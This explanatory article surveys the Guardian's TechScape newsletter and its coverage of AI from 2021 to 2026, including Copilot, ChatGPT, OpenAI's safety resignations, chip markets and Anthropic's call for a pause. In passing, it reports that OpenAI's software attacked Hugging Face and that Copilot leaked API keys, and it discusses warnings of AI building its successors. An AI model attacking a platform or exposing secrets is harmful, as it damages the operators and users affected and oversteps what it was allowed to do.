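# TechScape, the Guardian's weekly technology newsletter, and its coverage of AI

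## What TechScape is, who has written it and whom it reaches

TechScape is a weekly technology newsletter from the Guardian, a British daily newspaper that also has newsrooms in the United States and Australia. It began in July 2021. Readers sign up to receive it by email, and the Guardian usually publishes each issue as an article on its website too. Alex Hern, then the paper's UK technology editor, wrote it for its first three years. Blake Montgomery, the US tech editor, took over in the autumn of 2024. The first issue was about artificial intelligence, and the newsletter has covered the subject often since.

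### Why the Guardian started it

The Guardian sent out newsletters long before 2021, but desk editors started them whenever one seemed a useful extra, and nobody planned them as a group. Toby Moses became the paper's first head of newsletters that year. In Flashes & Flames' *How Guardian turns newsletter readers into subs* (2026), the write-up of a podcast interview, Moses recalls wanting emails that a named journalist writes from start to finish, instead of emails that repeat what is already on the website. He tested the idea with TechScape, which he calls "a kind of experiment", and says that it "grew pretty quickly", without giving a number.

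The experiment reflected a change in what the paper counted as success. Publishers had tended to judge a newsletter by its click-throughs, the number of readers who followed a link from the email to the website. In *Why The Guardian is betting big on newsletters and ignoring click-throughs*, written for the trade publication Press Gazette, Kersley (2022) reported that Moses played that measure down. Moses argued that nobody judges a printed newspaper by how many of its readers then visit the website, so an email shouldn't be judged that way either. But an email that has to stand on its own needs something readers cannot get from a list of headlines, and the Guardian relied on the writer to provide it. Moses had watched well-known journalists leave their papers for Substack, a platform where writers publish newsletters under their own names, and had seen how well personality-driven news was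 doing there.

The Guardian has no paywall and relies on readers who choose to pay. A newspaper that charges for access can use newsletters as a perk for subscribers or a free sample for potential ones. The Guardian uses them to build a base of supporters, as Moses told Byrne in *Newsletters*, a 2022 interview for the trade magazine InPublishing. It therefore emphasises habit, by sending the email at a fixed time, and voice. Byrne's article names TechScape as an example of the more personal style.

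Moses says the newsletter form lets Keza MacDonald, who writes the Guardian's gaming newsletter, Pushing Buttons, write in a way she would not in a news story or feature. The same is presumably true of TechScape. Each issue is signed by a writer who is free to give opinions, so its coverage of AI is poor evidence of what the news desk as a whole thought that week.

### The launch

On 15 July 2021, InPublishing carried the Guardian's announcement of TechScape, its "flagship" technology newsletter, which would go out on Wednesdays with Hern's analysis of the week's news. Newsworks, the marketing body for Britain's national newspapers, quoted Hern promising to discuss anything he and his readers found interesting, from AI to home mesh networking. Its notice also said that he had created a cryptocurrency, worked from a virtual-reality office, and covered both the Cambridge Analytica scandal,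 over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, and the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017.

TechScape's first issue more likely came out on Wednesday 14 July 2021 than on Tuesday 13 July, the date Newsworks gives. Newsworks and the Guardian's announcement both give Wednesday as the day of publication, and InPublishing's notice followed on the Thursday. The Newsworks notice also contains other mistakes, at one point misspelling Hern's surname as "Herd" and calling the newsletter a podcast. Still, the 14 July date is inferred, and the Guardian may have put the text online on the Tuesday and sent the email a day later.

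### The writers

Hern wrote TechScape until late summer 2024, ending with a farewell issue. Guest writers filled in during September. Montgomery took over that autumn and called himself the newsletter's "host".

The Guardian had hired Montgomery as US tech editor only a year earlier, according to *Guardian hires Montgomery to be US tech editor* (Roush, 2023). He had been technology news editor at Gizmodo and, before that, a reporter at the Daily Beast and BuzzFeed. He had also reported and edited for EdSurge, an education technology publication in San Francisco. The newsletter therefore passed from an editor on the UK side of the paper to one on the US side. Flashes & Flames describes the United States as the Guardian's fastest growing market, which would be one reason to want an American host, though Moses does not give this as the reason for the change.

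It is unclear who has hosted TechScape since September 2026. RSS Parrot, an automated service that relays websites' feeds to the social network Mastodon, lists issues from 20 October and 17 November 2026, and neither entry names a writer. Both issues are good evidence of the newsletter's current form, but Montgomery may not have written them.

### What an issue contains

Hern devoted the first issue to a new AI tool that, in Newsworks' summary, might offer a glimpse of the future of work or might be a cover for intellectual property theft.

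The issue of 17 November 2026 is structured differently. Its headline, "Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia CEO becomes a political proxy war", covers only the lead item. Nvidia makes the chips on which much of the AI industry depends, and Huang had resigned as its chief executive the week before, amid allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The standfirst, the line beneath the headline, links the resignation to the American debate over policy towards Beijing. It also introduces a second story, about a run of computer outages, by asking readers whether they too get the feeling that nothing works. The issue opens with "Hello" and carries a note that the text first appeared in TechScape, "a newsletter about how technology shapes our lives", with an invitation to sign up.

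The October issue, "The dangers of letting tech billionaires shape our world", also has two stories, one about the effect on Ukraine of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and one about music made with AI, which had divided artists and fans. These two share a theme, which is what happens when technology has too much control over people's lives.

The two issues from 2026, compared with the first, are consistent with a move from one long essay to a digest of several stories. Three issues are too few to show when that move happened or whether the change of writer caused it. Newsworks was also summarising the first issue for a launch notice, and might well have left out any shorter items below the essay.

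The newsletter often covers the same subjects as the Guardian's daily reporting. On 21 October 2026, a day after the issue on tech billionaires, the Guardian ran a separate article about fans rejecting AI-generated music. It published a long piece on the outages five days after TechScape had raised them. Because it is weekly, TechScape can also fall behind the news. The November issue went online at 14:50, and within about three hours the Guardian had posted two more stories on Huang, one on his willingness to return to Nvidia and one on his coming testimony to Congress. TechScape can add interpretation to a story moving that fast, which is roughly what the Guardian offered in its launch announcement.

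Moses told Byrne that on nearly all Guardian newsletters with a single author, a reply to the email goes straight to the writer. He considered this important, partly because the paper finds it hard to see what readers do with an email once they have opened it.

### Readership

Trade coverage of the Guardian's newsletters from 2022 to 2026 contains no subscriber count, open rate or advertising figure for TechScape, and the Guardian does not seem to have published any. The only public indication of its size is Moses's remark about quick growth, which he made when talking about his own first success.

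In May 2022 the Guardian told Press Gazette that its 50 newsletters together had over a million unique subscribers, counting a person who takes several newsletters only once. Byrne reported several million subscriptions that year, so many readers were taking more than one. By March 2026 the Guardian had more than five million unique subscribers across almost 60 newsletters, according to *Guardian's first Substack experiment is republishing food newsletter* (Tobitt, 2026).

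How much of the fivefold growth came from TechScape is unknown, and a few popular newsletters can account for a lot of it. Reclaim Your Brain, an eight-week series that the Guardian launched in January 2025, drew hundreds of thousands of sign-ups by itself. Feast, the weekly food newsletter, has more than 100,000 subscribers, and almost 70% of them open a typical issue. Moses describes the audience for Pushing Buttons as "quite small", though unusually engaged, and younger and more female than the rest of the list. TechScape's audience could be almost anywhere in that range. Since it has lasted five years, it may have tens of thousands or low hundreds of thousands of subscribers, but that is a guess based on the Guardian's other newsletters.

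The Guardian's privacy rules also limit how it can build the list. When the Reclaim Your Brain series ended, the rules kept Moses from moving its readers on to another newsletter, so readers of a popular series would have to choose TechScape for themselves. Moses and his team track sign-ups, cancellations, open rates and clicks. Unlike most Guardian editors, they also see how much reader revenue each newsletter brings in, so they presumably know quite precisely how TechScape is doing.

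TechScape also reaches people who don't subscribe by email. Anyone can read it on the Guardian's website, where it appears in the technology feed among the day's news, and a reader may open it without knowing that it began as a newsletter. Other services also carry it. The news app inkl republishes Guardian articles in full, while RSS Parrot relays only the headline, the standfirst and the first few words. In March 2026 the Guardian began cross-posting its Feast newsletter to Substack to see whether it would find new readers there, and Tobitt notes that other newsletters could follow.

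### Framing, and five frames for AI

A frame is the aspect of a story that a writer makes central. Two journalists can agree on every fact and still frame a story differently. For example, the Guardian reported in October 2026 that Barclays would cut 5,000 jobs and that its bosses credited productivity gains from AI. A writer might open with what the software can now do, the people losing their jobs, or the bank's profits. All three openings are consistent with the facts, but the choice largely determines what readers think the story is about.

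Most journalism about AI, including TechScape's, uses one or more of five frames. The examples here come from the Guardian's wider technology coverage in October and November 2026.

- What AI can do: the writer's main interest is the abilities of a system, or its limits. A report that a mathematician at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century problem about prime numbers, belongs here.
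- Catastrophic risk: the writer's main interest is the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The Guardian's podcast on AI and biological weapons, which followed a warning from the head of the British security service MI5, is an example.
- Present harms: the writer's main interest is damage attributed to AI already in use, such as lost work, false content, copying of creative work or pollution. Four students in Maryland sued after an AI system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and armed police detained them.
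- Money: the writer's main interest is who invests, who profits and whether the sums add up. Much of the coverage of Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 took this form.
- Political power: the writer's main interest is the relation between technology companies, their owners and governments, including elections, lobbying and regulation. The Guardian's feature on how tech became the villain of the US midterm elections fits squarely.

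The borders between these frames are not sharp. A story can mention a danger without being framed around catastrophic risk. Nils Pratley, the Guardian's finance columnist, began a piece on Anthropic's debut by quoting a warning that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks, but he used the warning to sharpen a joke about the share price. The column is about whether the company can be worth $2tn, so its frame is money. Likewise, a story about a new AI law may be about political power or present harms, depending on whether the writer dwells on who lobbied for it or on the people it would protect.

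The two TechScape issues from autumn 2026 show how much a headline can affect the framing of a story. TechScape presented Huang's resignation as a "political proxy war", though it could have treated it as a story about money, since Nvidia is among the most valuable companies in the world, or simply as a scandal. The October issue put a war and a dispute among musicians under one headline about billionaires. AI-generated music would fit more naturally under present harms, because it raises questions about who loses work and whose songs the machines have copied, but the theme of control links it to political power.

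## Alex Hern's coverage of AI, 2021 to 2024

### GitHub Copilot, July 2021

Two weeks before TechScape's first issue, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, released a preview of an AI assistant called Copilot. When a programmer types a comment or the start of a function, Copilot suggests anything from the next line to the whole function. Copilot ran on a model that OpenAI had trained on code people had published on GitHub.

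Hern gave small examples of what Copilot could do. *Copilot or Co-Conspirator?*, a York University law school blog post that discusses the issue, mentions two: sending a valid request to Twitter's API, the interface through which other software gets data from Twitter, and reading the hours and minutes from a system clock. Programmers routinely do simple tasks like these and often have to look up the details, so a tool that saves them the trouble is useful.

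Hern also reported two complaints about Copilot. Some programmers accused it of breaching copyright. Much of the code on GitHub carries a licence requiring anyone who reuses it to credit the author, and sometimes to share their own code on the same terms, but Copilot's suggestions came with no credit or licence. Copilot also appeared to leak working API keys, which act as passwords to other people's data. The issue therefore combined two frames, what AI can do and present harms, and Hern gave weight to both.

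Albert Ziegler, a machine-learning engineer at GitHub, studied Copilot's suggestions and concluded that it could quote code word for word but rarely did. Ziegler estimated that this happened about once for every ten weeks a programmer used it. At that rate, though, a million users would produce about 100,000 copied passages a week.

Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns on copyright, defended Copilot on different grounds. AI News quotes Reda's argument that copyright protects only what a human creates, so machine-generated code is not a "work" and cannot be a derivative work either. The first half is plausible, but the second doesn't follow, because a photocopier creates nothing and its owner can still use it to infringe copyright. Whether anyone owns Copilot's output is a separate question from whether the output contains someone else's code.

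Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022. By the summer of 2024 the judge had dismissed most of their claims, partly because they had not shown Copilot reproducing their own code exactly. The case went to appeal. Hern was right that the dispute was serious, though it did little to slow Copilot down.

### ChatGPT, December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Hern wrote about it the following week, as people were filling social media with its poems and jokes. He said such AI tools were already useful and expected the world to "get weird" as a result.

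When ChatGPT was days old, Hern framed his coverage around what AI could do. He had little other evidence to go on, since nobody had measured the chatbot's effect on schools, offices or the web, so he extrapolated from what it could write.

The claim about usefulness has held up well. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by the summer of 2025, according to Futurism, and presumably few of them kept using it for poems. The prediction of weirdness is harder to judge, because Hern named no date or particular event and almost any large change would count as a success. But one odd effect did appear in print within eighteen months, and Hern wrote another issue about it.

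### The labour behind chatbots, April 2024

The effect was a rise in the use of the word "delve". Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, noted that articles on PubMed, a database of medical research, were using it 10 to 100 times more often than a few years earlier. Many people had come to treat it as a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. When the investor Paul Graham called it a mark of bad writing, Nigerians on Twitter objected that the word was ordinary in their formal English.

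Hern suggested that the two facts had the same cause. To build a chatbot, a company starts with a model that predicts text, then refines it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers and vote for the better one, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. The work takes many hours, and companies such as OpenAI often send it to countries where people speak excellent English and wages are low. Under this explanation, if many of the voters were Nigerian, they would have favoured answers in the English they knew, and the model would have picked up their vocabulary.

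Willison called this "a pretty solid theory". Its premise about labour has support. In a later article for Tech Policy Press, journalists described a year-long investigation in which they interviewed workers in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya who train language models. They argued that hype about AI hides how companies exploit these workers.

The link to "delve" is weaker. Voters choose between answers the model has already written, so they could spread the word only if they picked answers containing it noticeably more often or also wrote sample answers themselves. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the method, by Long Ouyang and colleagues, includes a small survey of the people who did the work. The largest groups of respondents were Filipino and Bangladeshi, and none were Nigerian. OpenAI may well have used a different workforce for ChatGPT, so the survey doesn't refute Hern's theory, but it makes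 the theory look less solid than Willison thought.

Even if the theory is wrong, the issue moved the story from what AI can do towards present harms, which the ChatGPT issue had not done. Hern started from a quirk of the software and asked who had done the work and what they were paid.

### OpenAI and the Seoul summit, May 2024

A month later Hern wrote an issue from Seoul, where the governments of South Korea and the UK were holding the second international summit on AI safety. The summit was competing for attention with news from OpenAI. In the week before it, the company had lost the two leaders of its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people.

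One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. That August, Fortune (2024) recounted how Sutskever had helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days, after pressure from investors and employees. People from technology and business replaced the mostly technical and academic board members who had voted him out, and Sutskever lost his seat.

The other was Jan Leike, who explained his resignation in public. He wrote that safety at OpenAI had lost out to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Yet when OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team after the two men left.

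The news site Vox then reported that OpenAI's exit agreements asked departing staff to promise, for life, not to criticise the company, and barred them from revealing that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's rules said that leavers had to sign a general release, a document giving up legal claims against the company, to keep their equity. The release that OpenAI gave them added other terms, including the promise not to criticise it. Someone with a good lawyer could perhaps have offered a release without those terms, but a person who has just resigned and faces a deadline is unlikely to think of that.

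Hern wrote about Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign. Kokotajlo had worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. He believed that keeping his freedom to speak meant giving up equity worth most of what his family owned.

Altman apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, the clause should not have existed, and he had not known about it. Many people did not believe him. Tsai (2024), a blog that collected reactions, includes one from a reader who thought OpenAI's claim of a mistake was a façade and guessed that Sutskever had to stay until the company released its latest model. No evidence supports the guess, but it shows how little people trusted OpenAI by then. Within days, the company told former staff that it would not enforce the promises or cancel their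 equity, so Kokotajlo kept his.

#### What Hern inferred about self-policing

Hern compared these events with the agreements from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, 28 countries had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and leading companies had made a voluntary agreement to let governments test new models before release. Hern took the news from OpenAI as a reason to doubt that the industry could police itself.

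The implied reasoning is that if no law obliges a company to keep a safety promise, outsiders depend on people inside it to notice when it breaks one, to object, and if necessary to leave and say why. At OpenAI the people with that job were leaving, one of them said the company had stopped listening, and the company had a way to keep others quiet. A government that relied on OpenAI's word might not find out that anything was wrong.

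Fortune (2024) shared this reading. Two days after the summit opened, it described a company on the brink of civil war, with prominent insiders accusing it of abandoning its principles. Still, the argument has some gaps. Leike did speak out, forcefully. The press exposed the agreements and OpenAI withdrew them in about a week, which is a kind of policing, though by the press rather than the industry. OpenAI is also only one company, and Leike presumably would not have joined a competitor, Anthropic, if he thought every AI company equally careless.

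At the summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu, signed the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on "severe risks", as Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, reported. Each company promised to state what level of risk it would find intolerable and not to release a model that exceeded it. Because each would choose its own level, the new commitments had the same weakness that had worried Hern about the earlier ones. Semafor noted that far fewer people had come to Seoul than to Bletchley, and concluded that interest in safety was fading.

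Events since then mostly support Hern's view. The promise made at Bletchley had some effect, since British and American government institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. But the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, gave safety much less attention, and the US and the UK refused to sign its declaration. In 2026 OpenAI's software attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Platformer complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

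Researchers have kept resigning in protest, and no longer only from OpenAI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company Leike had joined. In *Will AI kill us all?*, an essay that draws on the Wall Street Journal, the commentator Doyle (2026) reports Coxon's warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If Coxon is right, moving to a more careful company did little to solve the problem.

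#### The alternative: the EU's law

On the day the Seoul summit opened, EU ministers gave final approval to the AI Act, which sets legal requirements instead of relying on promises. The Act had nearly failed over the kind of systems that companies like OpenAI build. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) explains that talks stalled over how to regulate models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and that negotiators reached a deal only in the early hours of 9 December 2023, after an extra day.

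The Act shows that statutes have problems too. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reported that by April 2026 the EU was considering delays to parts of it. Because the Act is not retrospective, a delay could also exempt systems that reach the market before the new date from some of the rules. But Tech Policy Press reported at the end of July 2026 that the EU was gaining new powers to enforce the Act, which the commitments companies signed in Seoul could not have provided.

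#### Slop

The Seoul issue also had a passage on "slop", a word for AI-generated material that nobody asked to read and that people publish in bulk without checking. Willison had helped to popularise the term that month. Like "spam" for email, it gave a name to something people already found annoying.

This subject broadens the case against self-policing beyond the control of superhuman machines. The promises at Seoul concerned severe risks, which do not include fake recipes or made-up travel guides, so a company could keep every commitment it signed and still help to fill the web with rubbish. Researchers are also unlikely to resign over such material. The issue therefore addressed both catastrophic risk and present harms, at a time when people who worried about one often regarded the other as a distraction.

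The word "slop" has lasted, and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025. Slop also remains a problem, and platforms set their own policies on it. Platformer found in 2026 that some were turning against AI-generated content while others embraced it. Members of the European Parliament proposed requiring companies to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine from 2 November 2026, Stephenson Harwood reported. That would help platforms that want to filter slop.

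### OpenAI's finances, July 2024

By July Hern also doubted whether OpenAI could cover its costs. The Information, a technology news site, had estimated that the company would lose $5bn that year. Hern used the estimate to argue that the gamble would pay off only if people used chatbots often. Plenty had tried ChatGPT once, but it was much less clear how many used it regularly. His argument about money depended on whether chatbots were useful, a question he had seemed to settle in December 2022.

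Other reporting supported the $5bn figure. *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, published in Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites a New York Times report from that autumn with the same number. Futurism later wrote that OpenAI had spent $2.50 in 2024 for every dollar it earned. At that ratio, a $5bn loss implies revenue of about $3.3bn, roughly what the company was reporting.

Zitron went much further than Hern and called OpenAI unsustainable, unprofitable and directionless. Hern's claim was conditional, which makes it easier to test. OpenAI did attract users, reaching 700 million a week within a year, but the money has been slower to come. Futurism reported that only 5 million pay, though that looks like OpenAI's count of business customers and is probably far too low for the total. A safer figure is that 90% or more of users pay nothing, according to the analyst Benedict Evans, quoted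 in Willison (2026).

Evans also thinks the habit is still missing. OpenAI talks of a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them, which Evans regards as a way to avoid admitting that the company lacks clear product-market fit. In his account, advertising partly covers the cost of free users and also lets OpenAI give them its best models, in the hope that they will use them more. This is the condition Hern set nineteen months earlier, when there were far fewer users. It was a good question to ask in 2024, and it remains partly open despite the growth in users.

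### The farewell issue and Hern's outlook

Hern's last issue, in late summer 2024, answered readers' questions on topics ranging from why the public distrusts technology to the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029. That date sounded eccentric for many years, but according to Coxon, people at the leading companies fear that AI could kill everyone by about then. TechScape had already covered several possible reasons for the public's distrust, including code copied without credit, badly paid workers, staff under pressure to keep quiet, and slop.

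Hern considered machine transcription, software that turns recorded speech into text, the most useful advance. The choice reflects his work as a journalist, since typing up an hour of interview by hand can take most of an afternoon. It also fits the rest of his coverage, because transcription is a dull job that people are glad to give up, and anyone who doubts the result can check it against the recording. Reading the time from a system clock, in the Copilot issue, was a similar task.

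Hern seems from these issues to have been fairly optimistic about the technology and much less so about the companies selling it. He believed in the tools early, when he could check what they did. His doubts were about consent, pay, candour and cost, and they grew as OpenAI did. He took catastrophic risk seriously enough to report from a summit about it, but in the Seoul issue he focused on contracts and resignations and left it to others to speculate about what a superhuman machine might do.

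Published reactions to particular issues of the newsletter are scarce, and mostly friendly. The York blog used the Copilot issue as a starting point, and Willison endorsed the theory about "delve". Ziegler and Reda disputed the charge that Copilot copies other people's work, but they were answering programmers, not Hern. No one seems to have published a direct objection to any of his issues.

His choice of transcription has dated a little. Transcription is still among the most dependable uses of AI, but writing code, the subject of his first issue, has clearly become a bigger one. In November 2026 Willison's blog listed an episode of Lenny's Podcast with the exaggerated title "Coding is solved—now what do we do?"

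## Blake Montgomery's coverage of AI since 2024

### The introductory issue and the first months

Montgomery introduced himself to readers in an issue headlined "An elite Silicon Valley school tests a tech fast". Many of the school's parents presumably worked for the companies that make the technology it was temporarily giving up. The subject suits a newsletter whose stated aim is to show how technology shapes people's lives. With that aim, its host can write about a school as readily as about a new model, and needn't explain how the model works.

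Much of TechScape's coverage in Montgomery's first months was about Elon Musk and the US election of November 2024 rather than AI. Musk, who also owned the AI company xAI, spent more than $250m supporting Donald Trump, and Trump then chose him to help cut government spending. Many of TechScape's later issues on AI are also about a few very rich men and what they want from governments.

Montgomery writes both the newsletter and news reports for the Guardian, and the two are easy to confuse. The journalist.net profile *Blake Montgomery* mixes them in its summaries of his articles from April to August 2026. The summaries give each piece's subject and argument but not his wording. Two of the 2026 pieces are certainly TechScape issues. One, from 18 August, opens with Montgomery's greeting as host, reproduced in *Meta's legal jeopardy is growing by the day* (2026) by the automated digest AInauten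 News. The other, from 24 March, has "techscape" in its Guardian web address. Both came out on Tuesdays, as did the October and November issues. A piece that joins two unrelated stories is probably an issue too, particularly if it came out on a Tuesday, though a colleague may have written part of it.

### DeepSeek and competition from China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of the underlying model's final training run at less than $6m, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips. On 27 January Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600bn.

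TechScape covered DeepSeek that month as a story about competition and money, in which R1 mattered because of its price. If a small Chinese company could train a good model so cheaply, American companies might be wasting the tens of billions they were spending on chips. But a company that learns to train models more cheaply may just train bigger ones, and spending kept rising. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Meta were investing so heavily in datacentres that the price of memory chips surged. "AI costs are coming to consumers", probably that week's TechScape issue, covered the effect on the price of computers and other electronics.

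Montgomery's worry about China has held up better. In July 2026 he wrote that Chinese companies were eroding the American lead. According to the *Blake Montgomery* profile, he pointed to capable models from Moonshot and Alibaba that anyone could download, often free, and to the state subsidies behind them. Some people in the Trump administration wanted to restrict access to these models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, which supports Montgomery's main claim. His contrast between a divided Washington and a unified Beijing is harder to check, because the Chinese government does not hold its internal debates in public.

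The November 2026 issue on Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia also concerned chips. In May, Montgomery had noted that Huang was not among the technology executives accompanying Trump to Beijing, and that his absence might limit any talks on semiconductors. When Huang resigned, TechScape again discussed him as part of the argument over China.

### Whether the boom was slowing

Another issue carried the headline "Is the AI boom finally starting to slow down?" A boom can slow in several ways, and two measures of it, sales and share prices, have since moved in opposite directions.

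Sales kept growing rapidly. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4bn to $17bn in a year, roughly a twelvefold increase. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, but growth of 47% every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Anthropic's sales are an imperfect measure of the industry's, because it may have taken customers from OpenAI. But suppliers were also doing well, and the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had reported record profits that spring.

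The doubts about profit were better founded. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m in the same quarter, after an operating profit the quarter before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It had also committed to about $895bn of future spending. Hern had asked in 2024 whether OpenAI could cover its costs, and Anthropic still seems to cover its own in some quarters but not others.

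Share prices did eventually fall. In June 2026 Montgomery described a "rocky week" in which Alphabet, Samsung and SK Hynix led a sell-off, and he sensibly wrote in the headline that there was "no sign of crash – yet". On 5 November the Nasdaq, an American share index heavy with technology companies, dropped 5.5% in a day, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, more than the 20% fall that investors usually call a bear market. Readers who took the "slowing down" headline as advice to sell would have sold early, and they would have been wrong to conclude from it that demand for AI was drying up.

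### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

Another June issue, "Anthropic surges as OpenAI struggles to keep up", reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and that its latest fundraising valued it at $965bn. Montgomery attributed Anthropic's rise to strong revenue growth and successful products, and wrote that OpenAI's competing products were losing ground.

Montgomery's evidence was good but mostly financial. According to a Guardian news report that month, OpenAI's own share sale was expected to value it at more than $850bn, so the gap was not large. A private valuation also reflects only what some investors paid at one moment. But ChatGPT still had a substantial lead in users, according to an August issue that was mainly about Google's difficulties.

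The June issue also covered Anthropic's public alliance with Pope Leo, whose encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, warned of the social harms of AI. The alliance was good publicity for Anthropic, though few companies preparing to sell shares would want to ally themselves with a critic of their product. Within days, Montgomery was asking about the company's motives.

### Musk v OpenAI

Musk had helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its original mission by turning it into a business. He wanted damages, new leaders and a reversal of the restructuring. OpenAI, which has had a licensing agreement with the Guardian since February 2025, answered that Musk had supported a similar change years earlier and that his money had been a donation, not an investment. The trial opened in California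 in April 2026.

Before the jury reached its verdict, Montgomery argued in "The personal pettiness of the Elon Musk v OpenAI trial" that the case was about grudges, and that the testimony and private documents had shown readers little about how to govern AI. The same issue reported that Meta and Microsoft were cutting staff while spending far more on computing. Those decisions affected thousands of workers, which made the quarrel look even smaller by comparison.

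The jury rejected Musk's claims in May because he had brought them too late. This partly supports Montgomery's view, since a ruling on timing doesn't settle whether a charity may turn itself into one of the world's most valuable companies. TechScape's issue on the verdict said that the larger questions about safety and concentrated power remained unanswered. But the ruling was not purely technical, because the defence depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he was suing over, and therefore on how much he understood of OpenAI's plans. "Pettiness" also understates what he was asking for. If he had won everything, a court could have removed the head of OpenAI and undone its corporate structure shortly before a share sale.

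Montgomery's lasting complaint was that a very small group of men was deciding the future of AI. This is an argument about political power, and it would hold even if AI did everything its makers promised. He repeated it a week after the verdict, in an issue on how OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, were racing to sell shares. The October 2026 issue on tech billionaires contains the same complaint about the war in Ukraine.

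### Trump's policy and Anthropic's call for a pause

In May 2026 TechScape described Trump as "emulating Xi Jinping on AI". He was considering orders that would make companies submit their most advanced models to the White House for review, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to national security assessments by the Commerce Department. A month later, an issue headlined "All signs point to Trump pushing AI growth" described an administration that favoured minimal regulation and perhaps buying stakes in the big AI companies.

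Both headlines describe something real, though they look contradictory. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) explains that the White House opposed AI regulation in principle while steering the industry through interventions in particular companies, with few published rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department put export controls that same month on Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, which the company had to disable for all users for two weeks. The June issue was right that Trump did not want a general AI law, but it was misleading about how much his government would interfere.

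That issue covered Trump's policy alongside a proposal from Anthropic. On 4 June the company had warned in a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, that within two years AI systems might design and train their successors with little human help. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily stop work on the most advanced models. Montgomery questioned why the company was saying this now, when it had filed to sell shares only days before and was still developing new models.

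#### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing" before the share sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). They argue that a company can't easily boast that its product is the most powerful ever made, but that warning the product may be too powerful gives investors and customers the same message.

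Regulation offers a second possible advantage. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, recalls Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris. Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. A large company can afford lawyers and testing that a new one cannot. A pause could help the leading company even more, because it would keep rivals from catching up, and in June 2026 Anthropic had just taken the lead by valuation.

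People who think the warnings are sincere can point to what AI researchers say when customers aren't listening. The journalist Jasmine Sun has gone to their parties and conferences and interviewed them off the record. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* reports that some of them think the technology might kill everyone and build it anyway. They seem to have little to gain by saying so in private. Some people have also given up good jobs over the issue, including Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Jacob Coxon at Anthropic.

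The sincere view can also explain why Anthropic kept working. Its proposal required rival laboratories around the world to agree, and someone to be able to enforce the agreement. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would overtake it and the danger would remain. A frightened company would therefore ask for a joint pause and keep working until it got one. Unfortunately, a cynical company would do the same, because its promise wouldn't require it to do anything until everyone else agreed.

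The share sale is weaker evidence of cynicism than it looks, because telling buyers that it would like to stop making better products does not obviously help a company sell shares. Advertising danger is also risky when the government can switch the product off, as the two weeks without Mythos showed. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk", which Fortune describes as a potential threat to the company's existence. A business that cared only about sales would probably have given way. But because that dispute was about military use, it shows only that Anthropic will risk its business for some of its principles, and it doesn't show whether the company sincerely wants to stop making better products.

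TechScape's question about Anthropic's motives was fair, but it gave readers little help in judging whether to be afraid, since the warning may be true whatever the motives. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. This is well short of AI systems building their successors alone, but it is movement in the direction Anthropic described. Platformer reported that some officials who had dismissed such warnings as self-interest were also reconsidering after seeing what a new model could do.

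### Public opinion and datacentres

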